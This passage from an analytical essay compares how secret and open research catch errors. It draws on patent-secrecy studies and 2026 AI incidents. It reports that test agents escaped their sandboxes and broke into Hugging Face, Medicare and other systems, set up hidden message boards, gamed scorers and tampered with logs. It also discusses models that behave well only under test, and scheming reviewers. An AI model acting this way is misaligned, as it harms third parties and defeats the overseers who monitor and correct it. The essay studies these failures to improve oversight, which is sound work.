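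Across all the patents, he found no detectable effect on whether later patents ever cited them. But among companies and inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those from 1940, relative to open patents. The office's contractors showed no such difference, perhaps because they could get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers.

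An effect that appears in only part of a sample can be a coincidence, so Gross ran further checks. There was no similar pattern among another 13,131 inventions that officials had considered keeping secret but did not, and that later received patents. There was also none in companies' citations of their own patents, which secrecy should not affect. The difference came mainly from inventions filed three or four years after the secret ones, and then faded. This suggests that secrecy delayed or prevented one generation of improvements but did not make people forget the original ideas.

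Gross could identify only about three-quarters of the secret applications, and his study leaves out the atomic bomb project because most of its patents stayed secret after the war. Patents did not list citations until 1947, so he couldn't use them to see what happened while the orders were in force.

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied that period using secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite an invention while it is secret, so they looked at the older patents that the secret inventions had built on. They matched 1,313 of these with 3,176 patents whose successors had stayed open. The matched patents were of the same type and year, and had received the same number of citations before the secrecy order.

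While an order was in force, the older patents led to about 40 percent fewer new inventions than their matches, and the shortfall continued after the order ended. Matching can't rule out a hidden difference between the two groups, but it is far better than comparing only the secret inventions that are famous.

Both studies measure later invention rather than error. An engineer who builds on an invention may discover that it doesn't work as described, so fewer improvements could mean fewer chances to catch mistakes. This is plausible, but neither study tested it.

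### What a fair comparison would need

De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe an ideal experiment in which they would observe the same invention twice, once secret and once open, and they concede that nobody can do this. The ideal experiment on errors would follow the same mistake through a closed community and an open one. A realistic substitute would need several things:

- A complete list: researchers must choose the projects before they know how any of them turned out.
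- Matched projects: the closed and open work should be similar in field, date, difficulty, budget and the tests available.
- Known errors: researchers need to know what there was to find, including mistakes that everyone missed.
- Dated stages: the record must date each error and all four stages of its removal.

A comparison of correction times would also need to count the errors that remain. If a closed group corrects 50 of 100 errors after an average of three months, and an open group corrects 90 of 100 after an average of eight, the closed group has the faster average but leaves five times as many errors uncorrected. The share of errors corrected within a fixed period, such as two years after each error was made, would be a fairer measure.

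An experimenter could compare open and closed review by planting errors. Suppose a laboratory prepares 200 harmless technical reports, each with a few deliberate mistakes, then publishes a randomly chosen half and sends the rest only to cleared reviewers. The experimenter would know when and where each error began. But the laboratory would have to warn readers that some reports contained planted errors, which would make them search harder than usual. The experiment would also show more about how people find errors than about how they come to accept corrections, since nobody's career would depend on defending a planted mistake.

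Historians could use old documents to study how researchers handled real mistakes. They could draw a random sample of technical reports from files that a government declassified because of their age, and match them with papers published in the same field and year. Specialists who did not know which documents had been secret could then look for errors in both groups, and the historians could search the archives for when each error was corrected.

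Such a sample would still be incomplete. The mass cancellation of secrecy orders in 1945 left fewer than 800 patent applications secret, mostly on nuclear energy, so outsiders still could not check the work that officials considered most dangerous.

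## How quickly have AI developers found errors in their own safety work?

Historians of secret research can rarely date every stage of an error. AI developers can do so more easily because they log what their models do and can search the logs afterwards. In 2026 several companies dated incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer on their own) had broken into other organisations' systems during testing or training. The table also includes an older error, an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

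| Failure | Began | Who noticed first | Developer knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering ChatGPT update (OpenAI) | 25 April 2025 | Users | By 28 April 2025 | Within days |
| Claude enters three organisations' systems (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 24 July | 30 July |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems (Google) | May 2026 | The testing firm, Irregular | Late July | 18 September |
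| Agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June 2026 (18 June in the US) | OpenAI, searching old logs | By 12 August | 24 September |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems (OpenAI) | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |

The ChatGPT error was corrected the fastest. An update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, praise almost anything people wrote. Users complained immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. According to OpenAI, some testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off, but its measurements looked good and OpenAI had no test for flattery. The error was easier to spot than most in safety work because millions of people were using the model and needed no expertise to see what was wrong.

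### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers share AI models and data. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

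The agents were OpenAI's. The company had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI later published a technical report that dates several earlier warnings:

- About 26 May: an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
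- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and identified the message board, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- 5 July: after the agents' activity had made a server crash, a second alarm led responders to discover that agents had taken control of it. They took the server offline and blocked the routes they knew about.
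- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, agents had set up another message board and reached the internet again.

At least one team had therefore seen agents escaping their restrictions more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Most of the delay came after detection. Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but when OpenAI repaired the server in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. As with the RBMK reactor, some people had seen the fault and judged that the work could continue.

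The repair was also too narrow, because OpenAI had blocked particular routes and the agents found others. Some of the agents in the July tests came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board was in use, so repairing the server could not undo anything the model had learned from the board.

OpenAI admits that some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were, because the report does not list the false alarms that the same staff presumably handled. But by 5 July the staff had proof that agents had taken over a server, which is much stronger evidence than an unexplained alarm.

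OpenAI discovered the break-in only after a further alarm on 19 July. Its staff found Hugging Face passwords and access codes among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server (Willison, 2026). OpenAI might have traced the attack without the public announcement, since it found the passwords itself, but Hugging Face's evidence let it make the connection within a day. OpenAI told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

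According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of computer security, because the agents had pursued their tasks in ways nobody intended.

### One faulty test, four companies

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems.

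According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. In fact, the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. Neither company noticed for about three months, but Anthropic found the error within about a day once it looked.

The delay is partly explained by how rare the incidents were: they involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading transcripts at random would have had to read about 15,000 for an even chance of finding one of the six. Checking the internet connection before the tests began would have been far easier, and Anthropic acknowledges that such a check, or live monitoring of the logs, could have revealed the problem sooner.

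The victims were no quicker to notice the intrusions. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its findings, and neither had noticed. In one incident, Claude had uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public software library. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 computers had run it. Nobody at Anthropic learned from the removal that its model was responsible.

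Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during tests by the same firm, Irregular. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. OpenAI and Meta also had breaches in Irregular's tests, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. The four competitors relied on one supplier, and its faulty set-up exposed them all, so having four companies run the tests gave little extra protection. Los Alamos and Livermore could similarly both miss a flaw in a computer code they shared.

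Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but told the public only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about the breaches in September. According to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Google argued that disclosure was unnecessary because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the targets as real. Some observers replied that the break-ins were themselves a serious failure of containment.

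Until then, Google had been one of the few AI laboratories without a disclosed security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). A ranking of the companies in August by published failures would have placed Google among the safest because its lapse was not yet public. The same selection effect distorts the historical record of secret research, although in Google's case it lasted weeks instead of decades.

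Anthropic disclosed its incidents within a week of finding them but took longer to interpret them. In July it thought they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had false information about where it was. In a later assessment, Anthropic put more blame on the models, which had disregarded or misread evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It now considered this a more serious form of behaviour it had described in earlier reports.

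The July review may also have been incomplete. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, after a researcher resigned over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

### How long Australia waited

The Medicare case has the best independent record, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from these documents. An OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files.

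The 97 days between the breach and the public announcement divide into three parts:

- Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach. It found the case in a retrospective search of billions of training and testing runs.
- OpenAI took another 29 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- The Australian government announced the breach 14 days after that.

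OpenAI emailed its warning about the breach to an inbox meant for public tips. Staff opened it about 35 hours later and confirmed the fault on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, but that investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

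OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. It may have needed part of the 29 days to establish this, but the portal stayed vulnerable in the meantime. A short early warning would have let Services Australia start repairing the portal while OpenAI investigated.

Of the four victims whose awareness of an intrusion is on record (Hugging Face, Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached), only Hugging Face detected it on its own. Developers therefore can't count on the people their models harm to report an error.

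### Rewards that took account of a model's reasoning

An error in training may not harm anyone who could report it. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Researchers read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. During reinforcement learning, a grader, often another AI model, scores the work, and training makes highly scored behaviour more common. If the grader also sees the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well while behaving as badly as before. Developers therefore try not to show the grader the reasoning.

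In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that they had sometimes accidentally graded their models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), during reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI found its mistake by building an automatic detector and scanning past training runs with it, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The error persisted through several releases, affecting models from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI saw no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

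Anthropic exposed the reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes for its Mythos Preview model. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how the same technical error had already affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate mistake had exposed the reasoning in a smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. The paper mainly criticizes the repetition, arguing that a company that has found one such leak ought to check for others.

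This error was much easier to find than the six runs in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. If 8 percent of episodes are affected, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains none is 0.92⁵⁰, or less than 2 percent. A check of that size would almost certainly have exposed the problem if the inspector had looked at what the grader received as well as what the model wrote, but apparently nobody did such a check for a long time.

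Outsiders had almost no chance of finding the error because they could use the finished models but not see the training records, and the error produced no obvious symptom such as flattery. The public learned of it only because the companies chose to investigate and publish what they found.

Anthropic has since disclosed more mistakes of this kind. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists several from the company's August 2026 report. For example, Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unrestricted agents use sensitive resources without monitoring. The public versions of such reports can omit material. In its report on the risks of Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed passages that might reveal commercial secrets or help people misuse AI, and gave the removed text to an internal team that stress-tests its conclusions.

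### A private benchmark and a public one

Errors in benchmarks, the standard problem sets that developers use to compare models, allow a rough comparison between closed and open work. If a benchmark is wrong, developers may misjudge what a model can do and which safeguards it needs.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, which keeps most of them private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. It first appeared in November 2024, and Epoch's June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

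SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks that anyone can download. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after programmers had screened the tasks for mistakes. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

Both sets of errors took about a year and a half to come out, so public access did not clearly speed up correction. The difference in error rates doesn't show that the private benchmark was worse. The flawed tasks the auditors found, 59.4 percent of 138, make up about 16 percent of the full 500, but the auditors did not examine the other tasks, and Epoch counted any error it addressed.

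OpenAI's method suggests that the flaws surfaced when they did because models had improved. When weak models fail a task, it is probably just difficult, but if excellent programmers and excellent models keep failing it, the task may be broken. This applies to both public and private benchmarks.

Publishing the tasks also meant that some ended up in models' training data, so a high score could reflect memory instead of skill. Epoch avoided much of this risk by keeping its problems private, but it lost the chance for outsiders to spot wrong answers.

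### What outsiders with access added

In early summer 2025, rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

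Each company used tests that the other had not designed, which makes a shared blind spot less likely. But the companies examined only the models' behavior and did not see each other's training records, so the exercise could not have revealed that a grader was reading a model's reasoning.

Investigators had closer access to the evidence after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood work on its premises for a total of six days, according to their statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the gaps they point out.

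Early accounts described the agents' attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. But Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours. Groups of them then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used a message board. If the investigators are right, hiding the answers better would not have solved the problem.

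However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the outsiders to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July all came earlier, and those weeks matter most for a study of how quickly errors are found. The outsiders could therefore explain how the agents behaved during the attack, but the account of why staff had not stopped the agents sooner comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

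A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US board that investigates plane crashes, required by law if companies refused. The complaint about scope is fair, but in six days with the records the investigators still made findings that nobody could have reached from outside the company.

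METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to go further by admitting embedded evaluators, but in the Hugging Face case OpenAI chose which week the outsiders could study.

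## What does the record predict for alignment research done in secret?

A sealed AI project would publish neither its mistakes nor its investigations of them, so it would have to make its own corrections.

Closed groups that corrected mistakes quickly tended to meet five conditions: more than one competent team, tests with clear results, an adversary ready to exploit any fault, rewards for reporting faults, and a way for critics to reach someone who had to act. The table compares secret work on governments' own ciphers, three other cases and a single AI project that publishes nothing.

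| Condition | Secret cryptography | Nuclear weapons | RBMK | Theranos | Sealed alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent competent teams | Some | Yes | Some | No | Some |
| Decisive tests | Yes | Until 1992 | Some | Yes | For some failures |
| Active adversary | Yes | Some | No | No | Some |
| Reward for reporting faults | Yes | Some | Little | No | Unclear |
| Route to someone who must act | Yes | Some | No | Only outside | Weak |

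Some secret projects had a separate group that could check the work. Los Alamos and Livermore could redo each other's calculations, and the NSA examined IBM's cipher. Other projects had less independent checking. Williamson at GCHQ had only a few colleagues to ask, both institutes that warned about the RBMK reactor shared responsibility for it, and no team at Theranos tested the whole machine. An AI company can set up a second safety team, but both teams would probably use the same models and tools, so they might miss the same errors.

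Codebreakers can prove a break by recovering a key, and until 1992 weapons designers could test a warhead by exploding it. Start-up tests of the RBMK reactor revealed the shutdown effect but not how dangerous it could become. Even a decisive test achieves little if people can ignore the result. Theranos had samples with known values to check its blood tests against, but its staff deleted inconvenient results.

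Secret projects have differed in whether anyone outside them was looking for their flaws. Foreign agencies attack the ciphers that governments use. Nuclear weapons designers had a rival laboratory looking for their mistakes, although no enemy could probe a warhead. Nobody was trying to make an RBMK reactor or a Theranos blood-testing machine fail. Hackers and curious users attack AI models after release, and a project that kept its models secret would lose this testing unless it hired its own attackers.

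Closed organizations have differed in how much they encourage people to find errors. A cryptanalyst's job is to find weaknesses. A weapons laboratory could gain by exposing its rival's mistake, but Roy Woodruff resigned his post at Livermore during a dispute over his own laboratory's claims. Soviet plant staff earned bonuses for production, and most of Theranos's internal critics left the company. AI companies pay people to look for faults, but outsiders can't see how managers treat someone whose finding would delay a launch.

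An AI company's managers can promise to listen to critics and still overrule them. GCHQ cancelled its Soliloquy cipher after its own researchers broke it. The American armed forces, however, did not always make the changes that weapons reviewers recommended. NIKIET could have redesigned the RBMK's control rods, but nobody forced it to. Theranos stopped only when a regulator intervened.

These ratings are judgements, and the conditions are only a hypothesis because they come from the same selected cases they are meant to explain. Insiders at Theranos and in the RBMK programme found serious faults early, so the last two conditions seem to explain most of the harm there.

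### A model that behaves well only during tests

Alignment researchers have tests for many failures that are easy to run and give clear results. To test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, they can state a false belief and see whether the model agrees. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test and count the failures.

The hardest case is a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. A cipher works the same way whether an examiner or an enemy attacks it, but a model might not. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the tasks it does not recognise as tests. If it never recognises a test, 69 tests give an even chance of catching it. If it recognises 99 percent of them, researchers need about 6,900 for the same chance. If it recognises every test, no number is enough, because a dangerous model would score as well as a safe one.

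Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem, called evaluation awareness, among the main limits of testing a finished model from outside. Researchers can also monitor models doing real work or examine their internals, but neither method gives as clear a result as breaking a cipher does. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, which would make records of their work less reliable.

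Openness could help because outsiders would devise more varied tests, some of which a model might not recognise. It could also hurt, because published tests can end up in training data, which may make them easier to recognise. A sealed project gives up the chance that an outsider will find a decisive test for this failure, though open researchers don't have one either.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

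In 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued against training artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret. He defined AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. His essay, AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, rests on four main premises:

1. There is a good chance that someone will train AGI before the end of the decade.
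2. Its developer will keep it secret for months. Kokotajlo guessed that companies already had new capabilities for about three to nine months before announcing them. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, for fear of rivals, public anger or a forced shutdown.
3. Only a few dozen people will therefore check whether the system is aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which of their concerns to take seriously.
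4. Some alignment failures lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Hurried development will probably produce at least a few of these, and a single one could be catastrophic.

He concluded that the most likely result was a misaligned AGI whose developers believed it was aligned. He also feared that even an aligned AGI would give a tiny group unprecedented power.

The second premise has some support. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally, although it disclosed this in its August risk report. One reader of the essay doubted that AGI could stay very secret, because everyone knows which problems developers must solve next. Knowing those problems might help outsiders guess what a company has built, but not whether the company has tested it properly.

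The third premise depends less on the number of people than it seems to. In the simple reviewer model, thirty people who each have an independent 10 percent chance of noticing an error would all miss it only 4 percent of the time, which leaves little for more reviewers to catch. Kokotajlo expected openness to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, but much of the benefit would come from people who did not share the project's blind spots.

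The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is also the hardest to check. No historical case in the table involved a product that might hide its own faults. Kokotajlo gave rough probabilities for different kinds of misalignment, but they add up to 95 percent and include two categories he did not define.

Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after deciding that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening. He noted that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

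He proposes that companies publish their best internal test scores and a safety case, a documented argument that they are not endangering the public. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, but he does not want them to release the models.

In the comments on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one critic objected that transparency would speed up other American companies, which probably can't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project. Rivals could use internal results to learn which research directions work and to attract investment. Another commenter replied that monitoring would limit misuse, and that the important question was whether closer competition would reduce spending on safety. The critic thought transparency would probably increase that spending, but the two did not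 settle how much it would help rivals.

### Reasons to keep research secret

Anthropic does not publish all its safety work because of the risks of misuse and of losing commercial secrets, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Sharing secrets with more organisations also gives thieves more targets. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and, in a later incident, probed its public systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

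A secret project can also keep its tests out of models' training data and employ many capable critics, as the Manhattan Project did. An AI project that recruited from several rival companies and paid some of its staff to attack its models could meet most of the conditions in the table. Kokotajlo doubted that a government would do this on a large scale, because it would see each extra expert as a possible leak.

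One alignment group chose secrecy partly to work faster. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, decided to keep most of its results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. Nate Soares, its executive director, explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that ideas about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that it was hard to predict which would. Some researchers who had been avoiding such ideas reported thinking more freely in closed retreats. Soares also thought outsiders gained little from half-formed theories that took a long time to explain.

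Soares expected substantial costs, including less outside scientific feedback, but thought the policy would speed up research overall. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the unpublished project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project tried to develop a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than current machine learning. Soares didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

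This is weak evidence against secrecy, because nobody ran an open version of the project for comparison and MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most published approaches. They shifted their main efforts away from the work within about three years and admitted the failure publicly, even though donors had given MIRI about $6.4 million that year. But Soares could not identify the error behind the lack of progress, and outsiders who had never seen the work could not help him.

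### AI models as reviewers

A sealed project might replace outside critics with AI models, which could examine its work without anyone else seeing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether such models can do part of an alignment researcher's job. They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to disguised harmful requests, in small open models.

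Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score was the fraction of the gap between the model's original behaviour and perfect behaviour that the method closed, so an improvement from 40 to 70 percent on a benchmark closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so they could not succeed by fixing only the easiest.

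For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who submitted ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent.

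Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. The agents were also repairing failures that people had already identified and learned to measure. The agents cannot make progress without a benchmark, so the study offers little reassurance about a model that behaves well only during tests.

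The agents also tended to choose similar methods. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power-seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Human researchers also follow fashions, but a project relying on copies of one model could try a narrower range of methods than a group of people from different laboratories.

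The search for cheating has the same problem. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the agents' code before each run and reviewed suspicious cases afterwards. The checks confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. If Opus 4.8 tends to overlook some other kind of cheating, the true figure is higher.

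In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The improved model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version. A sealed project might use each model to align its successor in the same way. This could work well for failures the project measures, but it could also pass a blind spot from one model to the next.

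*Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work to improve the tests. It also considers scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims. A scheming reviewer might conceal a fault rather than miss it. Adding more agents would not necessarily prevent this. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents can produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

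A project could look for shared blind spots by applying capture–recapture to the faults found by people, its own model and a rival company's model. But if the people all work for the project, they might still share its assumptions.

### Letting some outsiders in

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research argues that this access is necessary because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be one of these evaluators, but the dates of the attack support its argument.

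In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk team, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may speak to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

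These terms address two weaknesses of secret research. An employee with a concern can tell someone who doesn't report to Anthropic's managers, and METR can publish its criticism. But six people can examine only a small part of a large company's work, as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

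OpenAI has moved more cautiously. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI later told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company had the right to redact.

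On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not give them the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

Outside audits can also expose weak arguments. Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR saw some of the unpublished evidence and concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. In secret work, readers rarely see both the criticism and the expected response.

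These arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Critics could take their claims to such an agency, which would have the power to act on them but would also need enough expertise to judge them.

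Delaying publication could protect a company's temporary lead. A six-month embargo is much shorter than the two years journals typically take to retract a paper, but AI companies can release several models in six months. By the time an outsider finds a flaw in a training method, the developer may have used the method repeatedly.

Protected reporting would be most useful when someone inside already knows about a fault, as at Theranos. Kokotajlo proposes that companies let employees criticise the safety case publicly without prior approval. Staff could also take confidential evidence to an embedded evaluator. Neither channel would help with an error nobody inside has noticed.

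### Predictions and possible refutations

The historical record can't provide failure rates, but it supports several conditional predictions:

- If a failure has a cheap, repeatable test, a well-staffed sealed project will fix it about as quickly as open researchers would. Company records could refute this by showing that such failures routinely last much longer in sealed projects.
- If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a sealed project will usually take longer to find the fault than one that gives varied outsiders deep access. Researchers could check this by training models with hidden faults and giving insiders and outsiders the same access and time. The prediction fails if the outsiders find no faults that the insiders miss.
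- If managers can overrule critics without anyone outside knowing, most of the delay in fixing costly faults will come after the first internal warning. Dated records of many incidents would refute this if most of the delay came before anyone noticed the fault.
- If embedded evaluators can publish freely, companies will repair the faults they report sooner than faults in reports that the company controls. Similar repair times for faults of similar difficulty would count against this.
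- If a project relies on reviewers built from one AI model, people and other models will later find a group of faults that all those reviewers missed. The prediction fails if varied reviewers repeatedly search the same work and find almost nothing new.
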